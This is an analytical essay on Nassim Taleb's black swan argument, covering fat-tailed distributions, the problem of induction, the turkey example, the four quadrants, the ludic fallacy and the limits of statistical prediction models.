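# Taleb's black swan argument and the limits of prediction models

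## What a black swan is, and the library of unread books

A black swan is an event that an observer did not expect, that has an extreme effect, and that people explain afterwards as if they could have predicted it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the phrase this meaning in *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb grew up in Lebanon and traded options (contracts whose value depends on how far some other price moves) before writing about probability. The University of St Andrews, which hosts Taleb's *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007) on its history of mathematics site, reports that the book has sold more than three million copies and been translated into 31 languages.

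Taleb claims that a small number of black swans explain nearly everything important, from the success of religions to the events of a person's private life. He also claims that experts who build models on past data cannot give the probabilities of such events, and mostly behave as though the events did not exist. To support the first claim, he lists examples in the prologue (the war of 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet, the market crash of 1987) and asks readers to count the turning points in their own lives and consider how many came on schedule. This is weak evidence, since anyone who picks examples after the fact will tend to pick the surprises. Taleb grants that chosen anecdotes prove nothing and says that the idea rests instead on "the structure of randomness in empirical reality", so his argument depends on the statistics.

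Taleb defines a black swan by three attributes. It is an outlier, in that "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And once it has happened, people invent explanations that make it look predictable. The historian Bennett (2014), in *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, adds that it can also be a black swan when something highly probable fails to happen.

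The point about hindsight describes people's reactions rather than the event itself, and it makes the argument harder to test. If a critic says that everyone should have seen a certain crash coming, a follower of Taleb can reply that people say this after a black swan. The reply has some merit, but it would work equally well against a critic who was right. Only warnings recorded before the crash can settle whether people could have seen it coming.

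### The bird and the problem of induction

Grammarphobia's *Why a black swan is a rara avis* (2020) traces the image of the black swan to the sixth Satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, who describes a wife with looks, charm, money, fertility and ancestry as a rare bird on the earth, very like a black swan. The joke relied on the belief that black swans did not exist, and Europeans used the phrase in that sense for some fifteen centuries before Dutch ships reached western Australia. The Conversation's *A rare bird* gives the first recorded European sighting as probably that of the mariner Antonie Caen, who in 1636 noted black birds "as large as swans" at sea. The sighting that became famous came in January 1697, when Willem de Vlamingh's expedition went up what is now the Swan River. The record reads "They are quite black" and gives no sign that the birds amazed him. His men caught three and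 took them to Batavia, where the birds died before anyone could ship them to Europe.

John Stuart Mill, according to Australian Geographic's *Black swan*, used "all swans are white" in 1843 to show that many consistent observations can encourage a false conclusion, and Karl Popper later used the same example to argue that observation can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Both were dealing with the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about cases we haven't seen from cases we have. For that problem, a single black swan is enough to refute the generalisation, even if its discovery harms nobody outside ornithology.

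Taleb says that he goes one step beyond this "philosophical-logical question". He is interested in exceptions with large consequences, such as one that ruins a bank or starts a war. Bennett calls the problem of induction irrelevant to Taleb's sense of the phrase, but that is too strong. The fourth chapter of the book, *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, presents induction as the black swan problem "in its original form" and traces it back from David Hume through the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali to Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second century. Taleb adds a practical reason to worry about it. Although leaving the problem unsolved rarely causes harm in everyday life, a lender who has generalised from twenty good years may be ruined by an exception.

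### The turkey and the butcher

The same chapter contains the book's best-known story, which Taleb adapts from Bertrand Russell. Humans feed a turkey every day for a thousand days, and each feeding strengthens its belief that they are friendly and will feed it again the next day. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, they kill it.

The turkey reasons sensibly from its data. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula, puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Had the turkey applied it, on the thousandth night it would have been 99.9 per cent sure of being fed the next morning. Taleb points out that the bird felt safest when the danger was greatest. Its experience was worse than useless, because each day made it more confident without adding any information about the slaughter. He sees the same pattern in the large American banks that lent to Latin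 American governments. They reported steady profits for years and then, by his account, in the summer of 1982 lost nearly everything they had ever earned, when the borrowers defaulted together.

For the butcher, that Wednesday is an ordinary working day. Taleb concludes that a black swan exists only relative to somebody's expectations, and that people can get rid of it "by science (if you're able), or by keeping an open mind". Science can also produce black swans by persuading people that something cannot happen. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that relied on the methods of two Nobel laureates in economics and collapsed in 1998. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), his technical treatment of the subject, discusses the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers. He argues there that an objective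 model of black swans would be impossible and would also miss the point, because people differ in what they know. He treats an event as random for an observer who cannot guess it, whether or not it is random in some deep physical sense.

This does not fit well with the first attribute as the prologue words it. If *nothing in the past* can point to an event, nobody could have seen it coming. But if the event was only outside one observer's expectations, someone else may have seen it coming, and the observer could have asked them. Taleb settles on this second, relative reading, and the term has that meaning from here on. On that reading, "black swans are unpredictable" is close to true by definition and tells us little. It is more informative to ask how often someone, like the butcher, knew what was coming and could have been asked. At least one person always knows about a terrorist attack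 beforehand, while nobody knows that an earthquake is coming, though a geologist may know much more than the residents do.

Expecting an event can also change what happens. Taleb writes that if Americans had taken the danger seriously on September 10, 2001, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack the next day would not have happened. He argues similarly that if the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had been expected, fewer people would have lived on the exposed coasts and an alarm system would have been in place. The two cases differ more than he allows, because foresight could have stopped the hijackers but could only have reduced the deaths from the tsunami. His summary, "What you know cannot really hurt you", goes further than either case supports, since many known dangers still hurt people.

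A white swan is a high-impact event that people expected to happen sooner or later, as the butcher expected Thanksgiving. Taleb put COVID-19 in this class, though other writers called it a black swan. A grey swan falls between the two. It is an extreme event that nobody, or hardly anybody, has observed, but that people can conceive of and partly model. According to the book's *Glossary*, examples include earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes, but nobody can work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely. Whether an event is grey or black again depends on the observer. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound moved violently. Taleb plots that jump against the currency's history and finds it consistent with power laws, a family of statistical models. It was therefore a grey swan to anyone using those models and a black swan to anyone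 relying on the bell curve.

Black swans can be good or bad. Taleb counts most discoveries and notable technologies among them, and says that in scientific research and venture capital a person typically has little to lose from a rare event and a lot to gain. Good black swans tend to be slow, as with the computer, whose effects took decades to show, while bad ones tend to be fast. During the Lebanese war, Taleb's grandfather's enemies dynamited two of the family's houses in a few hours, and rebuilding them took two years.

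### Eco's library

The first part of the book opens with an anecdote about Umberto Eco, the Italian novelist and scholar, who owned some thirty thousand books. As Taleb tells it, most visitors marveled at the library and asked Eco how many of the books he had read. A very small minority understood that a private library is a tool for research rather than a way to boost its owner's ego. On this view, unread books are far more valuable than read ones. A library should contain as much of what its owner does not know as the owner can afford, and the number of unread books will grow as the owner learns more. Taleb calls these unread books an "antilibrary", and someone who focuses on them an "antischolar".

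Eco himself answered such visitors less solemnly. Dublin Review of Books' *Umberto Eco* records two stock answers to the question of whether he had read everything on his shelves. One was that these were only the books for next week, and the ones he had finished were at the university. The other was that he had read none of them, since why else would he keep them? Eco had also used the word "anti-library" a decade before Taleb's book, but in a sense unrelated to unread books. *Between La Mancha and Babel* (Eco, 1997) applies it to a satire in *Gulliver's Travels* in which professors propose to abolish words and have people carry around the objects they wish to discuss, so that nobody would need books.

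Taleb uses the story to encourage a habit of keeping track of what one does not know. People treat their knowledge as property and defend it. They circulate résumés of what they have studied, but nobody hands out an "anti-résumé" of what they have not. Surprises come from what people have not studied, and people misjudge how likely surprises are because they take what they do know "a little too seriously". A record of what one does not know would at least show where a confident forecast has no basis.

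An antilibrary covers questions its owner knows to be open, since the owner chose the unread books and can see their titles. The turkey, by contrast, did not know that Thanksgiving existed. The antilibrary is therefore a better guide to grey swans than to black ones. *Forget Your Antilibrary, Try Bacon Instead*, in Miller's Book Review, argues more simply that readers skim, consult and reread books, so dividing them into read and unread misdescribes any working library, and that a book hardly loses its value when someone reads it. The same review notes that the term "antilibrary" plays no significant part in the rest of *The Black Swan* and does not appear in its index. Bloggers and, eventually, home-decoration sites later made the term famous.

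Taleb's argument depends more on the chapters after the anecdote, which describe how the books already read can mislead. One problem is silent evidence, which is missing from the record because the people who would have supplied it failed or died. Bennett illustrates it with books on the habits of successful businesspeople. Many others went into business and failed, perhaps with the same habits, and nobody wrote their biographies. A reader who learns from the survivors will overestimate how much the habits help and underestimate the risk of failure. The problem is serious for rare events because the worst outcomes often leave nobody to report them.

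The other is the narrative fallacy, which the *Glossary* defines as the need to fit a story or pattern to a series of facts, whether or not they are connected. After silent evidence has removed some cases from the record, the narrative fallacy makes the outcomes of the remaining cases look inevitable. It produces the hindsight in Taleb's definition, and it does practical harm because people decide what to prepare for based on the story they settle on. Taleb recalls that after the crash of October 1987, traders braced for another one every October, although the first had no precedent.

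Taleb puts history among the chief offenders, and historians have some right to object. Bennett replies that Taleb confuses remembering the past with studying it. Psychologists have good evidence that memory tidies the past into stories, but a historian who builds an account from documents is not remembering. Bennett adds that few scholars are as sceptical about prediction as historians, which would be odd if studying causes made people overconfident about the future. He concedes more on silent evidence. Historians have worked since the 1960s to recover the lives of the losers, but information about the winners survives better, and historians cannot recover documents that no longer exist.

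### Thin tails and fat tails

How much a surprise matters depends on the quantity being predicted. A prediction model, such as the turkey's, is any procedure that turns past observations and some assumptions into statements about what has yet to happen. More elaborate models usually produce a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values a quantity might take, such as tomorrow's change in a share price or the height of the next person through the door. Most of the probability lies near the middle of the distribution. The tail is the part that contains the rare, extreme values.

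The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, which means that extremes are too rare to matter to the total. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extremes can dominate the total. Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan and the fat-tailed domain Extremistan. An extreme total in Mediocristan comes from several unusual values together, while in Extremistan it usually comes from one. Taleb illustrates this with height and wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000.

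The difference shows in how fast events become rarer as they grow. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations, a unit of typical spread. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and a value more than ten above it about once in 10²³. Doubling the distance has made the event some 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer, which for any practical purpose means that it does not happen. Many fat-tailed quantities follow a power law instead, at least approximately and at large sizes:

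P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

Here P(X > x) is the probability that X exceeds x, C is a constant, and α is the tail index, the exponent that determines how fast the frequency of events falls as their size grows. Doubling the size divides the frequency by 2^α anywhere in the tail. With α = 3, an event twice as large is 8 times rarer. A smaller α means a fatter tail.

An analyst who fits a bell curve to a quantity with a tail index of 3 will get the probability of ordinary days roughly right, but will misjudge the probability of the most extreme days by many orders of magnitude. Taleb uses the term "fourth quadrant" for decisions that depend on the size of those extreme events. The "ludic fallacy" is his term for borrowing probabilities from dice and card games, where the rules are known.

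Fat tails and black swans are different things, and Taleb complains that readers confuse them. A black swan comes from incomplete knowledge, which people have in every domain. In Mediocristan the resulting surprise does little damage, because no single observation can change the total much. Where tails are fat, the same ignorance can do far more damage. Taleb also points out that fat tails make upsets larger and less frequent, not more frequent as some believe. Under a normal distribution, about 68 per cent of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. When the tails are fatter, as in financial markets, that share rises to between 75 and 95 per cent, and the remaining variation is concentrated in fewer, larger moves. Someone who watches such a market for a few years will probably see fewer upsets than a normal distribution would have produced.

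## Taleb's statistical case: why past data say little about the largest events

An investor who has seen only quiet years in a fat-tailed market may mistake the quiet for safety. Taleb argued in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), an essay dated the day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, that a longer record and a better model help much less than people expect, and least with the largest events.

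### Many distributions fit the same record

People observe events, such as yesterday's price change or last winter's flood, and have to infer the probability distribution behind them. Taleb calls this the inverse problem and describes it as the greatest difficulty about knowledge that he knows of. Many distributions could have produced the same past events, and they give different probabilities for events that aren't in the past data.

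Suppose that daily changes in one market follow a bell curve, and that a second market behaves the same way except that it loses 40 per cent on one day in 5,000, on average. An analyst with 1,000 days of data from the second market has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such fall. If none appears, the analyst cannot tell from the data alone, with any statistical method, which market produced them. The falls cost investors about 2 per cent a year on average, and an estimate based on those data will omit this loss entirely.

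More flexible models make this problem worse because more versions of them fit the same past data. A bell curve has only two numbers to adjust, but an analyst who adds occasional jumps can choose from endless combinations of sizes and probabilities. Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician who brought power laws into the study of prices, used to complain that one can always fit jumps after they have happened.

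One enormous move is enough to rule out a thin tail, but a run of quiet days cannot rule out a fat one, because a fat-tailed quantity is quiet most of the time. Taleb calls this the masquerade problem. His example is Argentina's stock market, which fell so far on 12 August 2019 that anyone estimating its tail index had to lower the estimate at once. Raising it would have taken a very long stretch without large moves.

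He applies the same reasoning to the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, at least two of whom blamed their fund's ruin on bad luck, in the form of an event ten standard deviations from the average. The bell curve puts the chance of such an event at 1 in 10²³, while a fat-tailed alternative with a tail index of 2 puts it at 1 in 203. Taleb puts the two figures into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Someone who had been 99.9999 per cent sure of the bell curve before the event should afterwards give it a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The event was therefore strong evidence that the partners' model was wrong. Real analysts would consider more than two distributions, but adding other fat-tailed ones would still leave the bell curve with a negligible probability.

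### Rare events need long records

In August 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a financial economist who was surprised that markets had produced a string of events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb points out that the economist could not have got this figure from experience, so it must have come from a model. Rarer events provide fewer cases to count, so estimates of their frequency depend more on theory.

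Taleb's arithmetic is simple. An event that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish, and one that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. These figures are lenient. If an event has probability p on any day, and the days are independent, then in n days it will turn up about np times, give or take the square root of np. The relative error in its estimated frequency is therefore roughly

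1 / √(np)

With three expected occurrences, as in Taleb's figures, the error is 58 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no occurrence at all. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about a hundred occurrences. An event that comes once in 5,000 trading days would need half a million trading days, or about two thousand years of prices. It takes longer if the events come in clusters.

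A friend of Taleb's used borrowed money to buy a package of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) after a salesman said that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe". The friend thought this unanswerable. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, thirty years without a disaster rule out only a yearly chance of disaster above roughly 10 per cent. The record is therefore almost useless to anyone who would refuse a trade with a one-in-twenty chance of ruin each year.

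A large error in a small probability often does no harm. *Black swan talk*, Cook's account of a panel at which Taleb spoke to statisticians in Denver, gives the example of an army that wants to know what share of women meet its height requirements. Whether one woman in a million or one in a billion is seven feet tall makes no difference to the army, but the same gap in probability matters greatly to a company that insures against a disaster costing billions. For a $5 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5,000 if the probability is one in a million and $5 if it is one in a billion, and no one could feasibly collect enough data to tell which is right.

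Taleb concludes that knowledge of what an event contributes (its probability multiplied by its consequence) is "inversely proportional" to its impact. This is a rough rule, since the exact proportion depends on the distribution, but he is right that under fat tails we know less about the contribution of larger events. Under a power law, that contribution shrinks slowly as events get larger, so events larger than any yet observed still matter.

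A model can extrapolate from a short record, but its estimates of extreme events are very sensitive to its inputs. Taleb told a committee of the US Congress in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects* that small errors in a parameter can make an analyst understate the probability of a move of twelve standard deviations by a factor of nearly a trillion. Under a bell curve, the true standard deviation must be 27 per cent larger than the analyst assumed to produce a factor of a trillion. That is much more than the rounding error he mentions in the same passage, but errors of that size are common in finance, where the standard deviation of share prices often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

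### Averages that settle too slowly

Insurers and casinos rely on knowing the average outcome, not the frequency of each rare event. They can estimate that average because of the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent observations approaches the true mean, if one exists. For thin-tailed quantities, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

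The theorem describes what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity. Taleb is interested in how long the approach takes, and with fat tails it can take longer than anyone has. Consider a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a minimum value of 1 and a tail index α of 1.13:

P(X > x) = x^(−1.13), for x ≥ 1

Taleb associates this value of α with the familiar rule that 20 per cent of Italians own 80 per cent of the land. The main properties follow from the formula:

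Mean = α / (α − 1) = 1.13 / 0.13 ≈ 8.7

Median = 2^(1/α) ≈ 1.8

P(X > mean) = 8.7^(−1.13) ≈ 0.09

Half of all observations are below 1.8, and about 91 per cent are below the mean. Someone who looks at a handful of values will see mostly ones and twos and have no reason to suspect an average near nine. The values that lift the average are rare, and many of them are enormous:

| Size of value | Share of observations | Share of the mean |
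|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 92.6% | 26% |
| 10 to 100 | 6.9% | 19% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 0.04% | 24% |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 6 million | 17% |

In a sample of 1,000 draws, the largest value is typically around 600. Values above that account for about 43 per cent of the true mean, but the sample contains none of them. With a million draws, the largest value is typically around 280,000, and about 20 per cent of the mean is still missing. Taleb calls the missing part the hidden tail. The sample average is therefore usually too low, until a giant value appears and makes it much too high.

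With this α, more data reduce the error slowly. It shrinks roughly as n^(−0.115), compared with n^(−0.5) for a normal distribution, so halving it takes about 400 times as many observations. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) states that the average gains as much reliability from 10¹⁴ observations as it would from 30 observations of a normal distribution.

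Taleb's book gives several values for that number. For a nearly identical α, a table lists 1.86 × 10¹⁴ and the text beside it gives 10¹¹, while a later chapter gives more than 10⁹ times the number needed for a normal distribution. The values differ partly because there is no single correct way to match the spread of a distribution that has no standard deviation with the spread of one that does. If both start with the same average error for a single observation, the scaling rule alone gives about 2.6 million observations. Even this lowest figure would require ten thousand years of daily trading data, so the differences between the values do not affect the practical conclusion.

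The average of X^p is finite only if α is greater than p, so the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. A sample still has an average, but it does not converge to a finite value and tends to rise as the sample grows. Taleb and colleagues put deaths from pandemics in this infinite-mean class.

When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean exists but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is infinite. Software can still compute a standard deviation from any sample, but the result tends to rise as the record gets longer, and a margin of error calculated from it is useless. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating any quantity with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, meaning that its average will be too unstable to use.

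Above that level, the average is much easier to learn. By Taleb's calculation, 30 observations from a normal distribution estimate the average as well as 120 from a symmetric distribution with an α of 3, or 543 from a one-sided Pareto with the same α. Researchers often find an α of about 3 in financial returns. The Pareto example therefore represents land ownership fairly but exaggerates how hard it is to estimate the average return on a share index. The main difficulty with markets is measuring the spread of returns, which is what Taleb's evidence concerns.

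### How much a single day can weigh

The 2008 essay includes a chart of a portfolio of derivatives (options and similar contracts) exposed to British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Close to 99 per cent of the portfolio's variation over those twenty years came from one day, when the European Monetary System broke down. Taleb calls this typical of any social or economic variable. But derivatives can magnify a large move in interest rates, so the chart reflects the contracts as well as the rates.

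Taleb also tested the claim more broadly on prices using, he says, more than 20 million data points. *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* presents the results, first in a draft (Taleb, 2008) and then in a journal version (Taleb, 2009). The data cover share indices, metals, farm products, currencies and interest rates over periods of 16 to 56 years. Taleb estimates that they represent about 98 per cent of the volume traded. The text gives the number of series as 38, but the table lists 43.

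For each series, Taleb raised the daily changes to the fourth power, added them up and calculated the largest one's share of the total. With 10,000 observations from a normal distribution, that share should be about 0.6 per cent. It was 94 per cent for silver and 79 per cent for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The largest change in the S&P 500 came in the crash of October 1987.

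Fourth powers give large moves far more weight than small ones, so a fall of 20 per cent counts 160,000 times as much as a fall of 1 per cent. One day can therefore supply 79 per cent of the total without accounting for 79 per cent of the movement in American share prices over half a century. Taleb uses fourth powers because they determine how far an estimate of the variance can be trusted. Because one day supplies most of the total, an analyst whose data started in 1988, after that day, would have judged the estimate's reliability very differently. The risk models that banks used before 2008 relied heavily on estimates of variance.

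The headline cases are extreme. In only seven of the 43 series did a single day supply more than half of the total, and for wheat and thirty-year bonds the share was 2 per cent. The median share was 12 per cent, which is still about twenty times what a bell curve would produce. The table as a whole therefore supports the claim that these markets have fat tails, but gives weaker support to the impression that one day dominates each series.

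Weekly claims for unemployment benefit in the United States had looked fairly well behaved until April 2020, when, Taleb reports, one observation raised the kurtosis of their changes from 8 to more than 550. Kurtosis is a standard measure of fat tails that uses fourth powers, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. An estimate made in March from decades of data would have been too low by a factor of about seventy within weeks.

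Taleb's data don't settle how closely price changes approach a bell curve over longer periods, as defenders of standard methods say they do. He says he finds no evidence of this, but that fits poorly with his paper's own table, where kurtosis is lower for 66-day changes than for daily changes in 37 of the 43 series. For the Nikkei, the Japanese share index, it drops from 52.6 to 2.9. Some of the drop may be due to the small sample, since 23 years contain fewer than ninety such periods, too few to show a very high kurtosis. When Taleb returned to the S&P 500 with some 17,000 daily returns, he found monthly kurtosis no lower than daily.

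If the variance is unreliable, an analyst can fit a power law and work from its tail exponent, α. Taleb argued in his 2008 essay that α is also hard to estimate. He estimated it some 40,000 times from different samples of economic data and found a typical error of more than 1. For an event 100 times the size at which the power law begins, the difference between an α of 2 and an α of 3 changes the probability by a factor of 100. In his calculations, a change in α smaller than the typical error multiplied the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten. In his 2020 book, he was more optimistic, writing that good methods can estimate α with low error in some situations, a possibility on which extreme value theory depends.

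Finally, Taleb tested whether large moves in one year predict large moves in the next. For every series, he added up each year's moves larger than 7 per cent and plotted the total against the following year's. He saw no relationship. When he did the same with the average size of all moves, one period predicted the next quite well. He concludes that ordinary turbulence persists, but that past outliers do not predict later ones.

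This is suggestive, but Taleb judged it by looking at charts, and years with many extreme moves are so rare that he could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The test also concerns the timing of extreme events rather than their long-run frequency. A town may be unable to predict the year of its next flood but still have a fair idea of how many to expect in a century. Taleb's case that the long-run frequency is unknowable depends on his arguments about sample size, and the charts add little to those.

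### The four quadrants

How much any of this matters depends on what someone stands to lose. Taleb compares wine ratings with credit ratings. A buyer who trusts a bad wine rating gets a disappointing bottle, whereas mistaken credit ratings bankrupted banks. He therefore sorts decisions in two ways, by whether the quantity has thin or fat tails and by whether only the occurrence of an event matters or also its size. The result is a map with four quadrants:

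| | Thin tails (Mediocristan) | Fat tails (Extremistan) |
|---|---|---|
| Only occurrence matters | First quadrant: a bet on a coin toss | Second quadrant: a fixed-sum bet that share prices will fall by a fifth this year |
| Size matters too | Third quadrant: a company that pays pensions for life | Fourth quadrant: a bank that has invested borrowed money in mortgages |

Econlib's example of a first-quadrant decision is a baseball manager's order for a squeeze bunt, a soft hit meant to bring a runner home. The runner either scores or doesn't, and the manager has seen the play many times. Taleb puts a single patient's outlook among the decisions where it matters only whether something happens, and an epidemic among those where its size matters.

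The costs of the pension company in the third quadrant depend on how long its customers live, but no customer can live far longer than expected. The older people get, the fewer additional years they can expect. Taleb notes that in a developed country, a newborn girl can expect to live to about 79. A woman who has reached 79 can expect another 10 years, and one who has reached 90 can expect another 4.7.

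With a power law the expected excess grows along with the threshold. If α is greater than 1, the average of all values above some large K is

E(X | X > K) = K · α / (α − 1)

so the average stays at a fixed multiple of K however large K becomes. In market data, Taleb finds that losses worse than 5 units average about 8, and losses worse than 50 average about 80. Both ratios are 1.6, which corresponds to an α of about 2.7. He extends the idea to wars. One that has killed more than 5 million people should be expected to kill 10 million or more. There is no typical large war, and he points out that many people predicted the First World War while nobody predicted its magnitude.

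The Pareto example shows why errors do much more damage in the fourth quadrant than in the second. Suppose an analyst believes α is 1.13 when it is really 1. The analyst puts the chance of a value above 1,000 at 1 in 2,455, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Someone with a fixed-sum bet on that event has misjudged the odds by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who has to pay the full value expects such events to cost 3.5 per draw on average, when the true figure is infinite. Because the same error in α has a limited effect on a probability but can make an expected loss wrong by any amount, a good record of binary forecasts is weak evidence that the forecaster can judge losses.

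In the fourth quadrant, Taleb advises people either not to base decisions on statistical claims or to change what they are exposed to. Cook points out that an insurer that caps its payments no longer needs to know how bad the worst disaster could be. The cap moves the decision into the third quadrant, even though no one has learned more about disasters.

For many quantities, an analyst may not know whether the tails are thin or fat. For decision-making, Taleb puts this "I don't know" category in Extremistan as well. He does so partly because of the masquerade problem, since a record without extreme events does not prove that the tails are thin, and partly because the two possible mistakes differ in severity. Treating a thin-tailed risk as fat-tailed wastes some money on caution, while the opposite mistake may lead to ruin. Taleb compares this caution to refusing a glass of water that might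 be poisoned, which people would do without proof of poison.

This is a sensible default for acting under ignorance, but it doesn't describe how the quantity behaves, and it should be set aside when someone understands the process. Biology, for example, lets us rule out a person ten metres tall without a thousand years of measurements. The rule also assumes that caution does little harm. Where caution means forgoing a vaccine or a power station, a wrong classification in either direction can be harmful.

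### Where statistics still works

Taleb does not reject statistics. He writes that it "does wonders" in the first quadrant and that its methods work "surprisingly well" in the third. In the second he sees some well-known problems but no general failure. He says he has never disagreed with the statisticians who build the methods, and directs his anger at economists, regulators and risk managers who use those methods without understanding their limits.

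Taleb's concession is limited, because he also says that few decisions outside laboratories and research papers depend only on whether an event happens, not on how large it is. He places almost all economic quantities in Extremistan, along with everything whose tails are unknown. By his classification, most important decisions about money, war and disease fall in the fourth quadrant. Someone who thinks that more of these quantities have natural limits, or that contracts and institutions already cap many losses, can accept his mathematics and still place far fewer decisions there.

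The argument does not require an exact power law. Taleb uses power laws because a single number controls the weight of the extremes, and he says the argument would be the same with another fat-tailed distribution but would take longer to state. The lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat thinner tail, supports this claim when its spread is large. In a lognormal example that Taleb and colleagues plot, 85 per cent of observations fall below the mean, and half fall below 13 per cent of the mean.

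The sample-size calculations assume that future events will come from the same distribution as past ones. This assumption favours the forecaster, and Taleb calls it generous. If the process changes, even 10¹⁴ observations would describe only the old process.

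## Events that no model contains

A flood three times as high as any on record could ruin a company that insures houses. So could a court ruling that makes the company pay for damage its contracts had excluded. The problem of short records and fat tails applies to the flood, because the company's model includes flood height but the company doesn't know how high floods can get. No amount of flood data would help it predict the ruling, because the model has no variable for court decisions. Taleb claims both that models misjudge the extremes of what they include and that they leave some events out entirely. He tends to treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence. He means the second when he describes black swans as "things that fall outside what you can expect and model".

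### The casino and the ludic fallacy

The ludic fallacy, named after the Latin word for games, is the mistake of treating ordinary life as if it had the known odds of a game. In his draft chapter *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, Taleb asks two invented characters to assume that a coin is fair and that it has just come up heads 99 times in a row. He then asks them for the odds of tails on the next throw. Dr John, an engineer who works as an actuary, answers one half. Fat Tony, who made his money in repossessed houses and petrol stations, says no more than 1 per cent, because the coin has to be loaded.

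Dr John correctly answers the question as Taleb set it, but Fat Tony would be right about any coin he is likely to meet. A fair coin produces 99 heads in a row about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even someone who initially put the chance of a two-headed coin at one in a million should by now be practically certain that the coin has two heads. Dr John could do this arithmetic, but he doesn't because he has accepted the premise that the coin is fair.

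Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Black Swan* explains the fallacy by comparing a lottery ticket with shares in a drug company. The lottery publishes its odds and prizes, but nobody can look up the chance that the company will find a blockbuster drug or how much the drug would earn. If an investor's model gives a market collapse a probability of 0.01 per cent, that figure does not include the risk that the model is wrong.

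Taleb first presented the idea at a symposium on risk in a Las Vegas casino. He had planned to argue that a casino was the wrong venue because its games have fixed rules and computable odds, but the casino turned out to illustrate his point even better than he had expected. It had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance against cheats, but its largest losses and near-losses had other causes. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, which cost around $100 million. The managers had considered that the tiger might jump into the crowd, but not that it would attack the man who had reared it and let it sleep in his bedroom. A contractor, offended by the settlement the casino offered him for an injury, tried to dynamite the building. An employee who was supposed to post tax forms on gamblers' winnings hid them in boxes under his desk for years, which endangered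 the casino's licence and led to a huge fine. The owner broke gambling law by using the casino's funds to pay a ransom after his daughter was kidnapped.

Taleb puts these dangers at nearly 1,000 times the size of those in the casino's models. This rough estimate counts disasters that did not happen, such as the explosion, together with those that did. The casino had also spent heavily on reducing only the risks in its models, so losses to cheats may have been small because the surveillance worked.

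The statistician Robert Lund, in a 2007 review that MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* excerpts, grants the point and asks what exactly the casino is modelling and what its data represent. The records from the tables were the right data for modelling how much gamblers might win, and the model worked for that purpose, but they were the wrong data for working out what could ruin the business. On this view, the fault lay with the managers, who treated an estimate of gamblers' winnings as an estimate of the casino's total risk, and not with probability theory.

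Lund's questions also suggest a partial remedy, which is to study other firms' losses. Kidnappers, angry contractors and negligent clerks trouble many businesses, so a casino could have learned about them this way. It would probably not have found the tiger in other firms' records, except under some heading like "injury to a key performer". Broad headings cover more events but give managers less information about each, and a general record of performers' injuries would hardly have led them to expect a loss of $100 million.

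### Predicting the wheel

Some events are missing from every model because they depend on ideas nobody has had yet. In a passage that Holbo (2009) quotes at length in *Futures Past*, Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to write a comprehensive forecast for the tribe's chief planner. A forecast that leaves out the wheel will miss nearly everything important. But a forecaster who can describe the wheel already knows how to build one, so predicting an invention in detail almost amounts to inventing it.

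Taleb links this to a theorem, the law of iterated expectations:

E[ E(X | tomorrow's information) | today's information ] = E(X | today's information)

Under the law of iterated expectations, today's estimate of X has to equal the average of the estimates one might hold tomorrow, so anyone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it now. The law does not prove Taleb's point about the wheel, because it concerns a quantity that the forecaster has already named, and it allows someone to be sure of learning something tomorrow without knowing what. dsquared, a commenter on Holbo's post, similarly objects that Taleb applies the law outside the "small world" problems for which it is valid, where every possibility is already known.

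Karl Popper had a better version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which he aimed at Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the steps. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history. Nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, because anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

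Mises Wire replies that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, students cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this does not mean that an exam will include such questions. The article still predicts that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, as most people would. The reason to expect this is that they have done so often before, but that is an induction from the past, the kind of inference that Taleb teaches people to distrust.

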